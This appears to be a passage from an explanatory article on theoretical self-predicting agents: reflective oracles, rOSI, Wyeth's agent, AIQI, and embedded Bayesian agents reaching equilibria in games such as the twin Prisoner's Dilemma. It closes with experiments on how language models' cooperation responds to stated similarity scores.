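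In Kusum's theorem, the model gives a computable lower and upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, after every history. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, and K the length in bits of the shortest description of the bounds. If the bits come from any process that respects the bounds, then for some constant C

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2.

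If K + C is 100, for instance, the expected number of ξ's forecasts that fall more than 0.1 outside the permitted interval is less than 3,500 in an endless sequence.

The proof compares ξ with a corrected predictor, which moves each of ξ's forecasts to the nearest permitted value. A machine can compute the corrected forecasts from ξ's own, so the corrected predictor is in the class and can outperform ξ by only a limited total amount. Its expected gain is at least 2dₜ² at each step t, so these gains must have a finite sum.

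For an agent, the open bits can be its actions and the restricted bits can be its percepts. So rOSI learns that the percept repeats the action, however the agent chooses its actions. The theorem applies only to forecasts that ξ makes along the actual sequence, so it doesn't cover the forecasts the agent uses to evaluate actions it doesn't take.

### Conditioning only on the next action

The agent that Wyeth proposed in 2025 uses rOSI to predict its actions and percepts together. At each step it considers each available action a and chooses the one with the highest value of

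E[discounted future rewards | history so far, a],

where ξ supplies the probabilities. This is evidential decision theory applied one action at a time. The agent doesn't plan its later actions. It predicts them, in the same way as it predicts the weather.

An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, also predicts its future actions but keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle this separation makes little difference, since the two ways of forming beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. The original work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues give one, the class of strategies that a reflective oracle makes computable.

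An agent that doesn't fully control its actions benefits from predicting them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms makes it malfunction. AIXI would keep entering those rooms because it always plans to behave properly once inside. Wyeth's agent can learn from experience that it malfunctions there, and so stay out.

The agent never divides by zero because one of rOSI's hypotheses is that all the bits are fair coin flips. If this hypothesis has a description of c bits, ξ gives every history of n bits a probability of at least 2^(−c−n). The conditional expectation is therefore always defined, but it may be wrong.

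### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example from the forum author Diffractor. An agent on an island can stay or jump into the water. If it jumps, it can swim to a better island or sink and drown. It is an excellent swimmer. Staying is worth 1/2, reaching the better island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0.

The best policy is to jump and then swim, and AIXI would plan that if it knew the payoffs. Wyeth's agent would also swim once in the water, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. But before deciding whether to jump, it has to predict what it will do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability p, jumping is worth p to it. It therefore jumps if p is above 1/2 and stays if p is below 1/2, in which case it never finds out that it would have swum.

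Even an agent that faces this choice every day may never correct its mistake. A construction that Kusum uses for another purpose shows this. We change only ξ's forecast of what the agent does immediately after its first jump, giving swimming probability 1/3 and sinking probability 2/3. A sequence contains at most one first jump, so this change divides the probability of any sequence by at most 3. The new predictor is therefore still in the class and meets the dominance bound to within a factor of 3. But an agent that uses it and knows the payoffs always values its first jump at 1/3, so it stays on the island forever.

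The agent with an ordinary reflective oracle that always took the 5 dollar bill had a similar problem, because its estimate for taking the 10 dollar bill was arbitrary. Wyeth's agent gets its estimate from Bayes' rule and a universal prior, which gives weight to every hypothesis in the class, so the estimate is definite but may still be poor.

### Does it help if the agent trusts itself?

Wyeth proposed a theorem according to which an agent acts nearly optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. Let ψ be the true environment, π the agent's policy, and ψ^π(h) the probability of history h when π acts in ψ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proposed theorem has two parts:

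- If ψ is deterministic, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if ξ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) · ψ^π(h) for every history h, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value in ψ.
- If, in addition, only one action is ever best according to ξ and rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, the policy stays within ε of the best value at all times.

The condition on ξ means roughly that the agent assigns probability at least 1 − δ to being this agent in this environment. The second part excludes ties because the oracle breaks them at random, and an unlucky series of random choices could make the agent doubt that it is following π.

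Wyeth later found a gap in the proof and added a note that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof assumes that the agent doesn't badly underestimate what follows any action. The condition on ξ doesn't guarantee this for actions outside the agent's policy, because it only compares ξ with the histories that the policy produces.

Sink or swim is a counterexample. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.99 to the correct hypothesis about itself and its environment, 0.005 to a hypothesis on which it jumps and sinks, and 0.005 to one on which it stays. Let q be the probability of jumping under its policy. Under that policy the agent always swims after a jump, so the probability it assigns to swimming, given that it jumps, is 0.99q/(0.99q + 0.005).

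| Probability of jumping, q | Probability of swimming, given a jump | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | Jump |
| 0.00505 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0 | 0 | Stay |

Each row is an equilibrium between the agent's beliefs and its policy, and the agent trusts itself equally in all of them. In the last row, the agent is almost certain that it follows its own policy, which is to stay. If it jumped, it would rule out the correct hypothesis, leaving only the one under which it sinks. Staying is still an equilibrium if we replace 0.99 with any number below 1 and split the remainder in the same way, so no δ is small enough to guarantee the best policy.

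Wyeth thinks that cooperative oracles, which select a good equilibrium when several are consistent, may repair the theorem. In this example, such an oracle would choose the first row because it is best for the agent. The agent would still need some trust in itself. Suppose it assigned probability 0.004 to the correct hypothesis, 0.005 to jumping and sinking, and the rest to hypotheses on which it stays. Even if its policy were certain to jump, its probability of swimming given a jump would be 0.004/0.009, or about 0.44. Staying would then be the only equilibrium, so no oracle could select a better one. Nobody has yet proved a repaired theorem, and none of Wyeth's post titles up to mid-August 2026 announces one.

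### Learning by trying

Exploration can correct wrong estimates, as it did in the five-and-ten problem. Wyeth notes that if outside interference gives every action a fixed minimum probability at each step, the agent's estimates converge to the true values, which include the effects of that interference.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a related result for an agent called AIQI. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modeling its environment, using a mixture of many predictors that use past experience. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but to explore, it picks an action at random with a small probability τ. A reflective oracle can ensure that the mixture includes the correct predictor, which depends on AIQI's own policy.

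Kim and Lee show that for any ε > 0, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that, with probability 1, AIQI's value is within ε of the best possible value from the current history in the long run.

Suppose AIQI plays sink or swim every day, starts afresh each morning even if it drowned, and cares only about that day's result. With τ = 0.02, it jumps at least 1 percent of the time, so it learns what follows a jump. After jumping, it swims 99 percent of the time and sinks by accident 1 percent. Jumping is therefore worth 0.99, so it jumps on 99 percent of days and averages about 0.985 per day.

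If drowning is permanent, the same agent will eventually drown. It still meets the definition of optimality, because the gap is measured from the current history and no policy can do better once the agent has drowned. Asymptotic optimality in mean, which Thompson sampling achieves, has the same weakness.

Kim and Lee also apply their method to Self-AIXI. The earlier proof that Self-AIXI converges to optimal behavior assumed that the agent is "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth explains that in sink or swim, this amounts to assuming that the agent already knows it would swim. Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal without this assumption. No such guarantee can hold for every prior if the agent always takes the action it values most, because the agent with the altered predictor stays on the island forever.

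Wyeth's agent could avoid the problem by planning to swim before it jumps, as AIXI does. But it would then have to assume that it controls its later actions, and the robot at the nuclear site would go back into the radioactive rooms.

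## What do similar agents converge to when they learn about themselves?

An agent that learns about itself may also learn about others that resemble it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies games between several such agents. Two copies can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can also defect forever while predicting each other perfectly. The outcome depends on how strongly they suspect from the start that they are alike.

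### Beliefs about whole universes

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which receive the agent's actions and produce its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues replace them with universes, which produce both the actions and the percepts. A universe combines a policy for the agent with an environment, and the environment may contain other agents. An embedded Bayesian agent has a prior over universes and updates it after each of its own actions and each percept. It forecasts with a mixture, which averages all the universes' forecasts, weighted by the universes' current probabilities.

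Updating on its own actions can change an agent's predictions even when the actions have no effect on what it is predicting. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, the agent presses the left button 90 percent of the time and a light turns green 90 percent of the time. In the other, both figures are 10 percent. The button never affects the light. After pressing the left button, the agent should give the first universe probability 0.9, so it expects green with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent like Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, would still expect green with probability 0.5.

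The paper calls this kind of link functional similarity. If w is the agent's prior, the degree of similarity between a policy π and an environment ν is

log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))].

In the example, each universe has prior probability 1/2, as do its policy and its environment, so the similarity is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. As Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, the formula measures how strongly the prior links the policy and the environment, whether or not their programs have anything in common.

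The agents are evidential because they condition on their actions, but they can plan in different ways. A full planner seeks the best policy for its whole future, given what the mixture predicts will follow each action. The paper calls such a policy an embedded best response. A k-step planner optimizes only its next k actions and relies on its forecasts of its own behavior after that. With k = 1, it is essentially Wyeth's agent. Like AIXI, a full planner that knows the payoffs would jump in sink or swim, but it would also send the robot back into the radioactive rooms.

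Both kinds of planner need a "grain of uncertainty" to avoid dividing by zero, meaning the mixture must give every history and every next action a probability above zero. Including one universe of fair coin flips in the mixture is enough, as it was for rOSI.

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose an evidential agent believes the other player will match its choice with probability m, whichever choice it makes. It cooperates if m is above 3/4. An agent that is certain it faces a copy sets m to 1, so it cooperates.

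Meulemans and colleagues also work out what happens if the copies have to discover that they are copies. The copies play repeatedly, see each other's moves and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution over deterministic policies. Both defect if the two actions are tied. Since they run the same program and the game is symmetric, they always make the same move, but they don't know this in advance.

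Suppose they have both defected for k rounds. Let d be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in all those rounds. If the players are copies, only one policy has to fit this history, so its probability is d. If they are independent, two policies have to fit, so its probability is d². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

c = αd / (αd + (1 − α)d²) = α / (α + (1 − α)d).

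A copy makes the same move as the agent, while an independent player's move is unrelated to the agent's. If the other player is a copy with probability c, its probability of cooperating is therefore c higher when the agent cooperates than when the agent defects. The agent cooperates when c is above 1/2. This agrees with the threshold of 3/4 for m, because a player who matches the agent's move with probability m is 2m − 1 more likely to cooperate if the agent does, and 2m − 1 is above 1/2 when m is above 3/4.

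For example, let d = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, so that 10 percent of policies defect forever against a defector:

| Rounds of mutual defection | d | c if α = 0.2 | c if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.1 | (already cooperating) | 0.34 |

With α = 0.2, the copies defect three times and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.05, they never cooperate. They predict each other's moves better and better, but they can't learn from mutual defection whether the other is a copy or a program that always defects. They could find out more by cooperating once, but an agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to accept a lower expected reward to get that information.

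### Subjective and common beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent has its own beliefs, and these conditions hold:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response given its own mixture.
- Each agent's mixture gives every history the probability it really has when all the agents follow their policies.

In the approximate version, the mixture only has to be within ε of the truth in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the exact version, an agent may be certain that it won't take some action. Its beliefs about what would follow that action are then limits of beliefs that give every action positive probability, as in Spohn's dependency equilibria.

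An embedded equilibrium adds a common standard for judging actions that nobody takes. All the agents know one another's policies and share a distribution q over possible universes, which must include the true one. They judge an action by conditioning on it in the true universe, unless it has probability zero there, in which case they use q. Each policy must be a best response given these beliefs. The distribution q might reflect genetic kinship, for instance, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself.

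In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's policy draws its action independently. A player who sometimes takes both actions would therefore learn nothing about the other from its own choice, and would always do better to defect. A lone cooperator would get 0 when defecting guarantees at least 1. This leaves two possible equilibria:

- Both cooperate. This requires that, given the defection that never happens, the other player cooperates with probability at most 1/2.
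- Both defect. This requires that, given the cooperation that never happens, the other player cooperates with probability at most 1/2.

Sometimes neither requirement holds. Suppose that under q the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 but expects 2.8 from defecting. If both defect, each gets 1 but expects 1.8 from cooperating. So the game has no embedded equilibrium for this q.

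Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, because each agent can adopt the common beliefs. The converse fails in a game from the paper where each of two players chooses A, B or C. If both choose A, each gets 2. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. If neither does, the first player gets 6 and the second gets 1 when their choices match, and the first gets 1 and the second gets 6 when their choices differ.

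Suppose both players choose A. The first player may believe that its own B would come with the other's C, and its own C with the other's B. The second player may believe that its own B or C would come with the same action from the other. Each then expects a payoff of only 1 from switching, so this is a subjective embedded equilibrium. But no common q supports it. A player who departs from A alone gets 7, and if both depart, their payoffs sum to 7, so they can't both average 2 or less when they depart.

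Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium if q leaves the other players' policies unchanged when one player deviates. In a repeated game, if the players in a subjective embedded equilibrium believe their current actions are independent of each other, some Nash equilibrium produces the same play. Dependency equilibria can include correlated random choices, which independent policies can't produce. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any dependency equilibrium becomes an embedded equilibrium if the players first receive suitable private messages.

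### What the convergence theorems assume

The basic convergence theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agents play the same game over and over without end. They see all past actions and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent's mixture has a grain of uncertainty.
- Each agent's mixture has a grain of truth, where the truth includes the agent's own policy.
- Each agent plays an embedded best response.

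Then for every ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. This follows because the agents play best responses by assumption, and a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that a mixture with a grain of truth comes to predict correctly.

All the paper's other convergence results also need both grains. They differ as follows:

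| Agents and setting | Further assumptions | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Full planners in a repeated game | All agents have the same mixture | Embedded equilibrium |
| Full planners that see different things and must learn their rewards | None | Subjective embedded equilibrium with private information |
| k-step planners in the same setting, with k fixed | Two on the mixture's probabilities and one on actions not taken | The same, with nearly best responses |
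| Planners in the same setting whose horizon grows without limit and whose errors shrink to zero | None | The same, with nearly best responses |

For a fixed k, the assumptions about probabilities use a hybrid distribution, which takes actions from the agent's actual policy and percepts from its mixture's forecasts. The mixture must give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hybrid gives it, and the hybrid must give every history at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the true distribution.

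The assumption about actions not taken, called "sensibly off-policy", limits the gap between the best value the agent could achieve and the value of behaving as it predicts it will, both computed from its own beliefs. From some time on, the average gap after any action must be at most 1 + β times the average gap after the action the agent takes. Here β is a positive number with (1 + β)γ < 1, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If γ is 0.9, the average gap after another action can be at most about 11 percent larger than the average gap after the action taken.

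A one-step planner that stays on the island in sink or swim breaks this rule. If it expects to swim with probability 1/3, the gap after jumping is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while the gap after staying is zero. A two-step planner would jump, but it could still get stuck in a problem that requires one more correct move.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that no fixed k is enough in general. For every k, a k-step planner with some version of the Solomonoff prior never approaches an embedded best response in some computable environment, even though its mixture has a grain of truth. This refutes a conjecture from the original work on Self-AIXI that all reasonable hypothesis classes are sensibly off-policy. Wyeth pointed out the failure for Self-AIXI at about the same time but did not prove it rigorously.

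Full planners avoid this trap, but they can still have wrong beliefs about rewards they never receive. When agents have to learn their rewards, any deterministic policies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, including the policy of always taking the 5 dollar bill. Reaching such an equilibrium therefore doesn't mean that an agent chooses well. In a repeated game with known payoffs, an agent can work out its security level and won't accept a lower payoff.

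Linking beliefs about oneself to beliefs about the world can even make the trap worse, because an agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The paper suggests adapting Thompson sampling to these agents but leaves this for future work.

### Do short programs make agents expect a copy?

The copies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated only if α was high enough. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs supports a high α. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two different agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two copies takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the universe with copies is 2⁹⁸⁰ times as probable as the one with that particular pair of different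 agents.

The paper proves that the Solomonoff prior links policies and environments, whatever programming language is used to measure program length. For any number s, some policy and some environment have a functional similarity above s. The proof builds both from the same complicated subroutine, so that describing them together takes hardly more bits than describing one.

This doesn't show that the link is strong enough for cooperation, because opponents much simpler than a copy also fit a long history of mutual defection. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify an opponent that always defects and 20 bits to specify a copy. The defector is then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable as the copy, so c stays near 0.001 and the agent keeps defecting. The comparison with another 1,000-bit agent makes the copy look overwhelmingly likely only because it leaves out these simpler opponents. An agent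 with independent evidence that it faces a copy, as in the one-round version, doesn't need to rely on the prior.

The link also fades for actions that the agent takes regularly. As the agent learns its own policy, its forecasts approach the true probabilities, under which the players choose independently given the history. Taking an action that keeps a substantial probability then gives the agent almost no further evidence about the other player's current choice. This is the tickle defence again, with learning in place of introspection. Similarity can still support cooperation, but only through the agent's beliefs about defection, an action it never or almost never takes.

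On average over universes drawn from the agent's own prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that uses the same prior with the links removed. But the improvement can be zero even when the links are strong, because different priors over universes can produce the same mixture.

### The Reflective Universal Inductor

The convergence theorems require mixtures with a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues construct in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to universes. The second introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can consult an oracle about the predictor itself.

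A query to this oracle consists of a bit b, a threshold p and a history h. Let ρ(b | h) be the probability the inductor gives to b as the next bit after h. The oracle answers 1 if ρ(b | h) is above p and 0 if it is below p, and it may randomize if they are equal. Since ρ is a mixture over all permitted machines that use this same oracle, the oracle's answers must be consistent with forecasts that depend on those answers. The paper proves that a consistent pair of ρ and oracle exists for every prior that gives each machine positive weight and can be approximated from below by a program. It is not known whether the pair is unique.

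| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | The output of any oracle machine | The inductor's next bit |
| Leftover probability of machines that never stop | Goes to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Oracle calls | Unlimited | Limited for each output bit |
| Planning | Can look ahead without limit | Looks a finite number of steps ahead, approximately |

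The inductor is closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction because it doesn't fill in missing outputs. The paper interprets the missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ends. But the inductor requires each machine to compute a limit on its oracle calls before each output bit, and to stay within that limit. A machine can still find ρ(b | h) to any chosen accuracy by binary search, and ten calls narrow it to an interval of about 0.001. It can't compute exact values that depend on endless futures, however, so agents that use the inductor only approximate k-step planning.

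Removing arbitrary completions doesn't remove bad beliefs about actions the agents don't take. The failure of k-step planners occurs with any oracle, including this one. Both constructions also assume that all the agents share one uncomputable oracle, which makes their predictions of one another consistent in advance.

Wyeth, who was not involved in the work, describes the inductor as halfway between rOSI and logical induction, and considers the differences from rOSI "pretty technical". His group and the Google researchers independently arrived at the idea of predicting actions and percepts together with a grain of truth. The Google researchers replied that they had done most of their work before Wyeth and colleagues' 2025 paper appeared. They began with an interest in agents that learn alongside one another, and turned to AIXI and reflective oracles when they found it hard to formalize how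 such agents model themselves. They now plan to work with Wyeth.

### Language models that are told how similar they are

Meulemans and colleagues compare their mixture to a language model that predicts both its own actions and its observations. But developers train such models by adjusting them gradually on batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating, and a practical approximation would probably lack a grain of truth. The convergence theorems therefore don't apply to existing models.

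Experiments can still test whether language models treat similarity as a reason to cooperate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a score for their similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They took ten samples of each decision:

- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent.
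- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. It tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's choice.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent, in 70 percent of samples, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose both actions at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

Some models' written reasoning treated the score as the probability m that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. Under that assumption, with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold for cooperating falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

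Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for symmetric games based on a similar idea. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b. If b = 0, this gives a Nash equilibrium, and if b = 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best when they all follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, mutual defection is stable when b ≤ 1/2 and mutual cooperation when b ≥ 1/2.

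The experimenters supplied the scores, so the models didn't have to learn from experience how similar they were. The same paper cites a later experiment by Meulemans and others where language models infer similarity from past interactions. It also reports that Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other to reason the same way, not on whether they are the same model. Some models responded to very weak evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on random noise.
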